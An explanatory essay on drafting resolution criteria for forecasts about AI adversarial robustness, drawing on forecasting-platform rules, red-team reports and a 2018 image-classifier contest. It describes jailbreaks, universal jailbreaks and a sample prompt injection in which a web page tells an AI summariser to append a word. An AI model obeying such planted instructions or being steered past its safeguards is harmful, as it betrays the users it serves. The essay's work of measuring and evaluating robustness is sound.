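# Writing resolution criteria for forecasts about the adversarial robustness of AI systems

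## What has to be decided: forecasting questions and claims of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep behaving as its makers intend when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A forecasting question is a question about a future event that people answer with probabilities and that someone later settles, so that each forecaster gets a score. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding the outcome. A few lines are usually enough for a question about who will win an election or what next month's unemployment rate will be. Questions about adversarial robustness need many more, because people mean different things by "robust" and because a claim of robustness is also a claim that no working attack exists.

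Someone might have to judge the claim "by 2030, AI systems will be robust to attack" on the last day of 2029, with evidence like that available in the summer of 2026. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that two years of government testing had found a universal jailbreak in every system tested. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of prohibited requests. But in two tests of systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* described running several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The same toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and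 FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000.

A penetration tester, whose job is breaking into systems, settles the claim as No. Government testers got through every system they tried, and two of the four leading models fell for less than the price of a phone. An engineer who builds safeguards settles it as Yes, because the best-defended models withstood everything FAR.AI ran at them and the effort of an attack had gone up about fortyfold. Neither has a fact wrong. They part over whether "AI systems" means all of them or the best of them, whether "robust" means unbreakable or merely expensive to break, and whether "attack" takes in the attacks that nobody has tried yet. (FAR.AI's own reading of its result is cautious: "not a certificate of safety".)

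Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a similar dispute over a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. By late 2021 the bettors could not tell who had won because nobody had defined "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to finish specifying the question before deciding the winner.

### The parts of a forecasting question

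Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters who take part agree to the scoring method that the criteria define. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, at least one is likely to get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts carries little information about either interpretation.

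The headline is the one-sentence question that everybody sees, and it must match the resolution criteria beneath it. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators check that the headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria. "Will AI be robust by 2030?" would fail that check if the criteria covered only one chatbot and one month of testing.

The resolution criteria come next. On Metaculus, they must work as self-contained instructions, and they override the background text where the two conflict. The fine print is the part of the criteria that covers definitions and unusual cases. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend putting long details there to keep the main text readable. The fine print is as binding as the rest of the criteria, and in a question about attacks it will contain much of the meaning.

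A question also needs an open date, when forecasting starts, a close date, when it stops, and a resolution date, when the writer expects the answer to be available. On Metaculus, the resolution date is often only a guess and is not binding, so the guidelines require the question's text to state the period it covers ("before January 1, 2040").

The last element is the resolver, the person, panel, organisation or program that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, the site's administrators do this. They can answer Yes or No, or close a defective question without an answer, in which case nobody's forecast counts.

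A quick way to check a draft question is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether its criteria were met. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a failure, because the clairvoyant would first have to ask how to tell one kind of goal from another. It suggests replacing such a broad question with several narrow ones. "Robust to attack" fails the test in the same way, and it also has a logical problem.

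### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) deliberately use this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Much of the research they criticise had narrowed the term to small changes to an input that the model otherwise handles correctly. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

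A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, an AI homework tutor might be trained to give only hints, but a pupil gets it to reveal the final answer by framing the exchange as a scene in a play. If the same technique works for every subject, it starts to look universal, though testers use different thresholds for universality. FAR.AI's threshold is success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

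In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for somebody else. Suppose a person asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from the web, and the page contains a line telling any AI system to end its summary with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends with "pineapple", the injection has worked. The user here is the victim, unlike the pupil in the previous example, who attacked the tutor directly, so a question that covers only what users type would exclude this attack.

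Whether any of these counts against a system depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and who must get past an automated filter that looks for copies. Any failure to match the copy achieves the attacker's goal. The attacker can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the filter's internals down to seeing which uploaded clips survive. The order of moves also matters, because a defender who has seen the attacks can train a new filter on them. A filter that catches every copy with invisible pixel changes but misses every cropped copy is robust if the threat model allows only invisible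 changes and useless if it allows cropping, so a claim that the filter is robust can't be judged true or false until someone states the threat model.

### Why one demonstration settles a capability but not robustness

Most AI milestones on forecasting sites are capability milestones: a system solves a certain problem or passes a certain exam. Such a claim has the form

$$\exists\, t \in T:\ \mathrm{Success}(S, t)$$

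In words: among the attempts $T$ that the criteria allow, there is at least one, $t$, on which system $S$ succeeds. Whoever wants a Yes only has to produce that one attempt. A robustness milestone has the form

$$\forall\, a \in A:\ \neg\,\mathrm{Break}(S, a)$$

that is, for every attack $a$ in the set $A$ that the threat model allows, $a$ does not break $S$. A single break refutes it. A failed attack removes one member of $A$ from suspicion and leaves the others where they were. The denial of the second formula, "there is an attack in $A$ that breaks $S$", has exactly the shape of the first, so a broken system amounts to a capability milestone for the attackers.

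A "for every" claim is easy to resolve when the set is small enough to check in full. Metaculus once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021, and anyone could answer by going through a short list of published monthly figures. (The rate fell below 5%, so the answer was No.) The set of attacks $A$ is far too large to check this way. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, can receive $10^{100}$ different prompts of only twenty tokens. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that a list of checked cases covers all cases only if the list is known to be complete, and that in practice a defender's list never is.

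Their title uses logicians' names for the two forms when a computer can check each case, $\Sigma_1$ for "there is" and $\Pi_1$ for "for every". For idealised programs with unlimited memory, they prove a stronger result. Under mild assumptions, any automatic attacker, however good and whatever its rule for giving up, will give up on infinitely many unsafe programs and report that it found nothing. A better attacker finds more breaks within a given budget, but a run of failures looks the same whether no break exists or one has not been found yet.

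This theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs correctly, but it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program is safe. Kang and Kim explain that such a proof usually relies on a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that excludes the forbidden event. Engineers have verified real software this way. But the forbidden event must be defined precisely enough for a machine to recognise it, and "gives a criminal meaningful help" is not nearly that precise. For the large language models that most robustness questions are about, the resolver will therefore have to rely on test results rather than a proof.

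Long before language models, Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made the same point about security in general, arguing that observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. The same limit applies to attacks that paraphrase a text until a classifier changes its output. According to *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a failed search through a finite set of paraphrases certifies only that the set contains no successful attack.

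Failed attacks still provide some evidence of robustness, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much. Suppose a model gives harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of test prompts. If 520 roughly independent prompts produce no harm, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Such a test can therefore provide substantial evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. It also measures the rate under only one way of asking. An attacker does not draw prompts at random and needs only one that works, so even a very low rate is compatible with the robustness milestone, as written above, resolving No.

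Because of this asymmetry, a capability question can resolve Yes on any day before its deadline, while a robustness question can resolve No on any day but no single event can resolve it Yes. Even a clairvoyant who watched the whole future could not confirm a Yes, because they would see every attack that people try but none of those that nobody thinks of. Metaculus warns against questions with no clear mechanism for resolving No, because their only realistic outcomes are Yes and closure without an answer, which biases the forecasts. "Will system X withstand all attacks?" has the opposite problem, since it has no clear mechanism for resolving Yes. Resolving it Yes unless somebody reports a break would bias forecasts the other way, because an obscure system that nobody bothers to attack would count as robust.

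The asymmetry also affects which breaks people regard as fair. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, a 2026 position paper, objects that an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while critics expect a defence to hold across many models and adaptations of the attack. This objection may be right about how researchers judge one another. The writer of a forecasting question can address it by stating the conditions in advance, so that a break under conditions outside the threat model does not count.

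### Who needs an answer

Forecasters need one because without it they get no score, and without scores nobody learns whose judgement about AI security deserves trust.

Developers face the same problem, with more at stake, when they decide whether to release a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company and outside testers attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not conclude that none existed, and said that perfect resistance was probably out of reach for any developer at present. It released the model because, it said, the safeguards made jailbreaks narrow or very expensive. Testers can check that claim about breadth and cost in a way that they can't check a claim that the model is "robust".

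Governments have to decide whether to act on a reported break. In June 2026, the United States forced Fable 5 offline for about two weeks over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered too narrow to matter. Governments may also want to require a standard of robustness in public procurement, which is one of the uses FAR.AI proposes for its minimum standard. An official who has to enforce such a requirement is in the same position as a resolver, except that a government cannot abandon a badly written requirement as easily as a resolver can close a badly written question.

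### The choices, in order

The writer of a robustness question has to settle five things in order, because each choice depends on the earlier ones. The first is the break, meaning which output or action counts as a failure and how often an attack must produce it. Next come the system (the exact model and its safeguards) and the attacker (the access, knowledge and budget of the people trying to break it). These three choices define $\mathrm{Break}$, $S$ and $A$ in the formula, and making them would remove most of the grounds for disagreement between the tester and the engineer.

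The writer must then choose the evidence, an observable event that can stand in for "no attack works", such as a test of stated size that ends without a successful attack. Once the evidence is clear, the writer can name a resolver who is able to obtain it and competent to judge it. Last, the writer decides how to score the forecasts, allowing for the fact that the question can resolve early only if an attack succeeds, and for the possibility that the planned test never takes place.

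## How forecasting platforms turn a vague milestone into a question

Forecasting platforms have years of practice at turning vague claims into questions that someone can settle. Most of what they have learned from writing questions about elections and missile launches also applies to attacks on AI systems. Metaculus, where people compete for points, publishes the most detailed drafting advice. On prediction markets, people stake money instead. Kalshi, an American exchange regulated by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), offers contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Polymarket runs a similar market that uses cryptocurrency.

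### Drafting, step by step

Question writers start by stating the event and defining its terms. Metaculus tells them not to worry about being too pedantic, and to give examples of what does and doesn't count. Polymarket Guide's *Rules* illustrates the need for this detail with a market on how many "Gold Cards", a route to US citizenship priced at $5 million, the Trump administration would sell in 2025. The government might have renamed the scheme, so any new programme that gave legal residency in return for payment also counted. A question about one company's chatbot needs a similar clause, because the company can rename or replace the chatbot while the question is open.

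The writer then decides whether the question is about the truth or about what a particular source reports. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the truth unless its author stresses otherwise. Kalshi's contracts instead settle on whatever the named source shows at a stated time, regardless of later revisions. Suppose a developer reports in December that its model survived a test, and in January an outsider proves that one of the December attacks worked. A question about the truth should then resolve No, while a question about the developer's report has already resolved Yes.

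Tying a question to one source is risky when the source has reasons to keep quiet. Rethink Priorities describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, which required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea did launch a missile, but the department told the exchange that it would make no statement because the details were a matter of national security, and the contract resolved No. The only party able to confirm that an attack on an AI system succeeded may be the company that runs it, which has at least as much reason to say nothing.

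Writers therefore name a fallback. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket's market on the 2024 presidential election would resolve once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had called the same winner. If they never agreed, it would resolve to whoever was inaugurated. This is a good fallback because an inauguration happens in public on a known date. A Kalshi contract on golf tournaments instead ranks its sources, starting with the sport's governing body and then ESPN. The simplest fallback is a default answer. In one of Polymarket Guide's examples, a market on customs revenue resolves No if the Treasury hasn't published the figure by February 28, 2026. That is harmless for customs revenue, but a robustness question that defaults to "unbroken" when no test report appears would give a developer an incentive to cancel the test.

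Dates should be absolute and include a time zone. For an event that may or may not happen, such as a reported break, Metaculus advises closing the question shortly before the resolution date.

As of November 2024, Metaculus' guidelines rejected any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question was important enough to justify the effort. Nobody can repeat a serious attack on a language model that quickly, so a robustness question on Metaculus has to rest on a finding that somebody else has published, unless the moderators agree that it deserves an exception.

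After writing the criteria, the writer checks the headline against them. Solflare's market *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* resolves on whether OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI (artificial general intelligence). OpenAI could announce this without having attained AGI, or attain it without an announcement. Prediction markets leave part of this check to the customer. Polymarket warns that the title describes the question but the rules define how it resolves. According to Kalshi's *Rules Summary*, even the short summary beside a Kalshi market omits part of the binding text.

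The AGI market's second defect is that it depends on somebody saying particular words. Metaculus' checklist advises against this unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. Its example of a poor question is when the losing candidate in the 2020 US election would concede. A public figure under pressure will choose vague wording, and forecasters will then disagree about whether it counts. Regulators also worry about manipulation. According to *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026), the agency's staff now want exchanges to meet a higher standard before they list contracts on whether a person will say a certain word. "Will the developer describe its model as robust?" is a question of this kind, and the developer's lawyers would probably decide the answer.

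The last check is whether the question gives anyone a reason to do harm. Metaculus asks writers to imagine stakes high enough that someone interferes with the outcome, and to avoid questions where the interference would be illegal or harmful. Rethink Priorities quotes an account of interference with a Polymarket question about how often the musician Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He did, and at least one trader made $30,000. Anyone who bets that an AI system will be broken has a similar motive to pay for the attack. That does little damage if the question counts only attacks made in an authorised test, but a question that counts break-ins at a bank using the system creates a financial incentive to commit a crime.

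All this has to happen before the question opens, because platforms limit later repairs. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once forecasting has begun. Polymarket can publish "additional context", but this cannot change the question's fundamental intent. Kalshi has kept more freedom. In a 2022 filing, it reserved the right to replace a source that had become unreliable, and to change the related terms, after trading had started. Rethink Priorities suggests paying people to find flaws in a draft, as Polymarket was doing in 2021 with bounties of hundreds of dollars.

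The platforms' own rules also change. In 2021 Polymarket sent ambiguous cases to its Markets Integrity Committee, but under its current rules, holders of the UMA cryptocurrency token vote on answers that have been disputed twice. Metaculus used to recommend closing questions half to two-thirds of the way to resolution, but dropped the advice when it changed its scoring. In March 2026 Kalshi moved to amend its rulebook after a dispute over a contract whose subject had died, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. In July 2026 CFTC staff told exchanges to stop filing broad templates that leave the event or the source open. Mondaq's *CFTC Staff Clarifies Self-Certification Rules For Event Contract Series* explains that an exchange must now identify the source and the method of settlement before it lists a contract. Some platform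 rules will probably change before a question that runs until 2030 resolves, so whatever matters to the outcome belongs in the question's own text.

### The clairvoyance test

The clairvoyance test comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. In the test, an imaginary clairvoyant knows every future fact but not what the question's writer had in mind. A question fails if the clairvoyant would have to ask what a word means before answering.

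Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders put more than $47.3 million into a Kalshi market on who would perform at the game, and over $10 million into a similar one on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show, but she had no microphone and did not audibly sing. The broadcast showed everyone the relevant facts. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket decided that she had performed, while Kalshi read its own terms more narrowly. The episode also drew national attention to a rule that lets Kalshi settle at the last traded price when it considers an outcome unresolvable, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

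The test detects only unclear wording. The North Korean missile contract passes it, since a clairvoyant would have seen that no confirmation was coming and answered No without hesitation. But that answer was of little use to anyone who wanted to know about missiles.

### Six ways a question can fail

Parallel, a small company that tried to build shared tools for AI forecasting, gives a fuller list of faults in *Best practices for question writing*. All six turn up in questions about robustness.

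The clairvoyance test is designed to find ambiguity. Parallel's examples are terms with many meanings, such as "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge". An ambiguous question about robustness is "Will any leading assistant follow an instruction planted in a web page?" An assistant might notice a planted instruction to say "pineapple" and quote it in a warning to the user. The answer would then contain the word even though the assistant wasn't fooled, and forecasters could disagree about whether it had followed the instruction.

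A question is underspecified if its words are clear but leave out a case that might occur. Parallel gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if a journal article finds commercial speech recognition better than human listeners. The criteria don't cover an article that finds the software better in some domains but worse in most others. A robustness question could have the same problem if it asks whether a published evaluation will find that a certain model resisted every attack. Two evaluations might come out in the same month, one that found no successful attacks with English prompts and another that found several with Swahili prompts.

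Sometimes an event satisfies the criteria but has nothing to do with what the writer wanted to know. Parallel calls this spurious resolution. A question about loss of life in the South China Sea, meant to measure military tension, could resolve Yes because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" could resolve Yes if the US government took over Ford to make cars, since Ford has a self-driving research division. In a question about robustness, the same problem could arise with a chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that". No jailbreak succeeds against it, because it never gives a harmful answer. Criteria that test whether attacks fail will count this useless chatbot as robust unless they also require the system to keep doing its ordinary work.

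Trivial pathways are harder to spot, because the outcome may look reasonable. Parallel's example is "When will there be a superhuman Angry Birds agent using no hardcoded knowledge?" The game poses an interesting problem, since a program must predict how falling objects behave. But few people were entering the yearly competition, so the forecast depended almost wholly on whether anyone with money and skill would try. Questions about many defences against attack have the same problem. Suppose a university group publishes a new way to protect an image classifier, and a forecasting site asks whether anyone will publish a break within two years. If no researcher thinks the defence is worth a paper, no break will be published however weak it is, so forecasters who understand this will study the habits of researchers and ignore the defence.

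Parallel's fifth fault is failed parameter tuning, which means choosing a threshold that makes the question uninformative. A useful threshold is one on which informed people disagree. A question about when AI could do 100% of jobs may have a very different answer from one about 99.999%, because of a few odd occupations such as underwater basket weaving, Parallel's example. At the other extreme, the answer to whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion in 2020 is obvious. For robustness, "Will any model resist every one of ten million attack prompts?" may depend on a single freak reply. "Will expert testers need more than ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak in some leading model?" is hardly worth asking, because the UK AI Security Institute has already reported a case that took more than seven hours.

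The sixth fault is a bad incentive, where the forecast that earns the best score differs from what the forecaster believes. If forecasters are asked whether the world will end in 2024, they should enter the lowest number the site allows, whatever they believe, because nobody will be around to be scored if it does end. Selective publication can create the same incentive in a robustness question. Suppose forecasters are asked whether a model will pass its developer's attack test, the question closes without a score if the developer publishes no result, and the developer publishes only good results. A forecaster who gives the model a 30% chance of passing should still enter something close to 100%, because the forecast will be scored only if the model passes. The published average would then make forecasters look very confident in the model.

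### Dafoe's test of an indicator

Several of these faults come down to a gap between the event someone cares about and the event that the question measures. In his research agenda on AI governance, Allan Dafoe states the gap in terms of two probabilities. Let $E$ be the important event, or something close to it, and let $Y$ mean that the question resolves Yes. A good indicator has

$$P(Y \mid E) \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{not } Y \mid \text{not } E) \approx 1$$

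The question should almost always resolve Yes if the important event has happened and No if it hasn't. Doctors call these two properties sensitivity and specificity when they evaluate a medical test.

The university's image classifier shows how a question can do perfectly on one condition and badly on the other. Let $E$ be "the defence withstands every attack that the threat model allows" and $Y$ be "nobody publishes a valid break within two years". If the defence is truly robust, no valid break exists to be published, so $P(Y \mid E) = 1$. Now suppose that it is weak, that there is a 20% chance of a competent team attacking it, and that such a team would find the weakness 90% of the time. Then

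$$P(\text{not } Y \mid \text{not } E) = 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

Suppose a well-informed observer initially gives the defence a 10% chance of being robust. If the question always resolves Yes for a robust defence and has an 82% chance of doing so for one that isn't, the probability of Yes is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.82 \approx 0.84$. Forecasters would be right to answer 84%, but a newspaper could misreport this as 84% confidence in a defence that the forecasters think is probably broken. A Yes would also be weak evidence of robustness. By Bayes' rule, it would raise the probability that the defence is robust only from 10% to $0.1/0.838$, or about 12%.

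If the question instead requires a paid contest in which a competent team certainly attacks, the second probability rises from 0.18 to 0.9. Forecasters should then expect Yes only 19% of the time, and a Yes would raise the chance of robustness from 10% to about 53%. The defence is the same in both versions, and so is the skill of the attackers. (These figures are invented, and in practice the 90% would be the hardest to estimate.)

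Dafoe also gives reasons why an indicator might go wrong. People may reach the target without the important event being near, as with the chatbot that refuses everything. An indicator may also depend on something irrelevant, such as whether researchers come to see the target as a symbol. A famous company's safeguards attract attackers who want the prestige of breaking them, while attackers may ignore an obscure company's weaker safeguards, so comparing the two companies by published breaks would partly measure fame.

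### Questions that are easy to settle and questions that matter

Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract pays out if a named organisation has the top-ranked model on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, on any day before the deadline. Someone checks the ranking at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time, and a tie for first place doesn't count. These rules make the contract easy to settle, but the result shows only which model voters preferred, and the contract names no second source in case the leaderboard closes.

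Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* market depends on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused development or training "for safety reasons". The terms don't define that phrase or set a minimum length for the pause, and they cover a pause on any model or on "any other AI research". Read literally, they would be met if a company announced that a fire alarm had interrupted an experiment for an afternoon. No sensible person would settle the market that way, so traders have to guess which pauses would count.

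Rethink Priorities argues that some looseness in the criteria can be worthwhile if a trusted arbiter is allowed to follow the spirit of the question. If precise criteria turn out to measure the wrong thing, the arbiter cannot correct them. But loose criteria require forecasters to predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event. Some will stay away, either because they find that problem duller or because they fear that the arbiter has bet on the question.

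A platform can instead ask several narrow questions that are each easy to settle and together cover the broad one. To forecast whether the US will decline as a world power, Metaculus suggests asking whether it will lose first place in the IMF's ranking of national economies, whether the dollar will cease to be the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. For robustness, a platform might ask how many hours of expert work the first universal jailbreak will take and how many leading developers' models will survive the same contest. Forecasters have limited time, though, so each narrow question gets less of it. Some may also find "Will testers need more than 40 hours?" much less interesting than "Will AI be safe from hackers?"

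The set of narrow questions is the better choice for most robustness forecasts. An arbiter can go by the spirit of a question only if everyone agrees on what that spirit is, and the penetration tester and the safeguards engineer in the opening example didn't agree.

### Shared definitions

Writing careful definitions takes time, and most writers start from scratch. Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was an attempt to provide definitions that writers could reuse. A writer could invoke the dictionary's definition of a term by using the term and adding a tag with the version number. One of its sample predictions was that someone would make image classification robust against adversarial examples by 2023.

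The version number lets the dictionary's editors fix a flawed definition while questions already open keep the old wording. Sharing definitions across questions also means that forecasters need to learn each one only once, and it makes answers to different questions easier to compare.

The drawback of keeping a definition elsewhere is that many forecasters won't read it. For a similar reason, Metaculus tells writers not to make one question depend on another. It argues that every term matters and that a link hides the complexity, whereas repeating the text makes forecasters look at it again and perhaps find a fault. A mistake in a shared definition also spreads to every question that cites it. The reference itself can be wrong too. The sample prediction about image classification cites version 2 of the dictionary, which doesn't exist, since the latest release is version 0.3.0. Copying the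 full definition into the fine print, with its version number, keeps most of the benefit and removes this risk.

### Either-or criteria with an expert fallback

Parallel also released a free database of 76 questions about AI progress, many of which grew out of its work with Metaculus. Its "Robustness" column rates how well each question avoids the six faults and is unrelated to adversarial attacks. One highly rated question asks whether a neural network will score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. It resolves Yes if someone credibly reports such a score on a set of problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper. Failing that, it can resolve Yes if a council of experts judges it 95% likely that a competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried, or decides with 95% confidence that a result on some other benchmark is equally impressive.

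The second route deals with the Angry Birds problem, since the question no longer depends on whether a laboratory happens to be interested. The third protects the question against a benchmark that everyone abandons. But someone has to convene the council, which takes much longer than 15 minutes, and forecasters again have to predict its opinion. Each route added with an "or" also makes Yes more likely. Under the first route, the program with the best score on a benchmark may still lead partly because it was fitted to that benchmark, a fault that Parallel admitted it had no good way to fix.

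The obvious adaptation for robustness is to count a defence as broken if someone demonstrates a break, or if experts are 95% confident that a competent team would find one. This would catch a defence that specialists can see is weak but nobody has attacked. However, experts would rarely be 95% sure of anything about a defence that nobody has studied, so the question would resolve "unbroken" by default. The writer can instead count a defence as unbroken only if experts are 95% confident that it would hold. An unstudied defence would then fail, as it should, but a sound defence may also fail if its developer can't persuade a panel to look at it.

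## What earlier robustness questions asked and how they fared

In September 2018, Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, which set out rules for a contest between people who build image classifiers and people who try to fool them. They proposed paying the attackers, so that no defence would look strong merely because attackers had neglected it. The rules do the same job as resolution criteria, though the contest wasn't a forecasting question, and they give an idea of how much a robustness milestone has to spell out.

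### A contest over birds and bicycles

The classifier in the contest labels each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The organisers chose this task because it is trivial for people and modern classifiers get ordinary photographs right every time, but a program without machine learning could not do it. The defence is broken if the classifier makes a single confident mistake on a valid image.

The contest allows unrestricted attacks, so attackers may use any input, not only small changes to a given picture. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, mention new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of image generators. Attackers also receive the defence's source code and trained model, so they can test attacks on their own computers for as long as they like.

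This freedom creates a labelling problem that the older research didn't have. A photograph of a bird still shows a bird after an attacker makes invisible changes to it, so nobody needs to check. When the attacker can submit any image, someone has to decide what it shows. The contest sends each image to at least three people and counts it only if all of them answer "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. By giving either answer, a labeller also states that they expect no colleague to give the opposite one. A labeller who is sure but thinks a colleague might disagree should therefore choose "I'm not sure", which removes the image.

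Labellers also reject an image if the object fills less than half of it, runs off the edge, is partly hidden or is only a toy, drawing or sculpture. Attackers may make the image however they like, but these rules limit what it can show, despite Brown and Olsson's promise that they may submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle". A sparrow half hidden by a branch doesn't count, though a camera in a park would capture many of those. The organisers wanted to make the task as easy as possible for the defenders. The exclusions also spare the resolver many arguments, but they mean that a surviving defence would have been tested only on clear pictures of whole, real objects.

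A defence may abstain on every image that an attacker sends. The rules exclude classifiers that abstain on everything by requiring each defence to answer at least 80% of a private set of clean images and to get all of those answers right. A defender could still try to build a classifier that recognises the private images and abstains on all others, so the organisers reserved the right to run extra tests for this.

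Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer to image $x$, and $h(x)$ for the label on which the humans agree. A defence wins if

$$\forall x \in X_{90}:\ f(x) \in \{h(x),\ \text{abstain}\}$$

where $X_{90}$ is the set of valid images that people submit during 90 days. This is still a "for every" claim, but about a finite list that the organisers hold on their own server, and anyone can check it by running the classifier on the list. The rules thus replace "no attack works" with "no attack that people sent in during these 90 days worked".

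The value of that replacement depends on who sends attacks and how hard they try, and much of the rulebook is designed to encourage that effort. Every few weeks a review board would "stake" the most promising defences by attaching a small cash prize for whoever broke them. A team could also stake its own defence with its own money. Half of the total prize pool would go to the first defence to survive 90 days after staking, and the other half to attackers. Each team could submit ten images a day, or 900 over the full period. Because attackers could first test their images privately on a copy of the classifier, this cap limited spending on labelling more than it limited the search for a successful attack.

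Under the rules, defenders can appeal to the review board, which can order more labels or decide the dispute itself. Board members can't win prizes, and they stand aside when a submission comes from a colleague or a recent co-author. Before paying the defender's prize, the board would recheck every image the labellers had rejected, in case one was a valid break.

Brown and colleagues left the size of the contest's prize pool to be decided later. Ninety days without a successful attack would be much weaker evidence of robustness with $1,000 on offer than with $1 million. The contest also had no closing date, so a forecaster would have needed to add one.

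### What became of the contest

In a warm-up before the main contest, defenders faced three fixed attacks that the organisers supplied. The main contest would open once the community had "conclusively solved" these, according to the project page for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. An undefended classifier got 1.6% and 4.0% of images right under the two attacks that alter pixels slightly. By January 2019, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Lehigh universities had scored at least 95% on every measure. An entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, dated 14 December 2019, has 100% in every column of the leaderboard copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*.

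In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. There is no sign that they launched it, and the 90-day clock seems never to have started for any defence. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a directory entry for the project, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020.

The rules explain at length how to judge whether an image shows a bird, but they don't specify who decides that the warm-up is over, by what standard or by when. The perfect score alone could not settle that question, because Brown and colleagues had written a defence of a few lines that stopped two of the three fixed attacks without making the classifier any harder to fool, and had warned that others would do the same by accident.

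If a forecasting site had asked in 2018 whether any defence would win the prize by the end of 2025, the question would have resolved No without providing any information about the robustness of image classifiers. Forecasting it well would have depended mainly on knowing how often researchers finish their side projects. A question that relies on a planned test needs a rule for how it resolves if nobody runs the test.

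### A forecast on the same ambition

Six months after the announcement, on 11 March 2019, Metaculus opened a question on the same subject, *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (number 2644). It closes on 29 December 2030. By 2025 it had attracted 78 forecasters. Their median date was 21 September 2026, with half of the probability between 18 August 2024 and 27 July 2029 and 16.8% after the end of 2030. Another copy of the page, with 77 forecasters, shows a median about four weeks earlier.

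Neither copy preserves the resolution criteria, so only the headline can be judged, and it shares its key word with the contest. If the criteria depended on the contest's prize, the question can't resolve with a date unless someone revives the contest. Otherwise, Metaculus' administrators need another published finding that image recognition has become robust, and it isn't obvious who would publish one.

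The headline is also ambiguous because it concerns a date, and no single event marks the arrival of robustness. Suppose someone publishes a defence on 1 June and nobody breaks it by 30 August. The date could be 1 June, 30 August, when the defence had survived long enough, or the later day when a journal reported this. The choice changes every forecaster's score. The 2018 contest used the ninetieth day after staking, and a question writer could have copied that rule.

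The forecasts look neglected. In 2025 the lower quartile was a date in 2024, so forecasters together gave a 25% chance that the event had already happened, though the question was still open. Some may have believed that it had happened and the administrators hadn't noticed. More likely, people entered a guess years earlier and never updated it. Anyone reading the forecast in 2025 needed to remove the probability that lay in the past and scale up the rest. Removing only the 25% before August 2024 raises the chance of "after 2030" from 16.8% to $0.168/0.75$, or about 22%. If the probability is spread evenly between the published quartiles, it also moves the median from September 2026 to early 2028.

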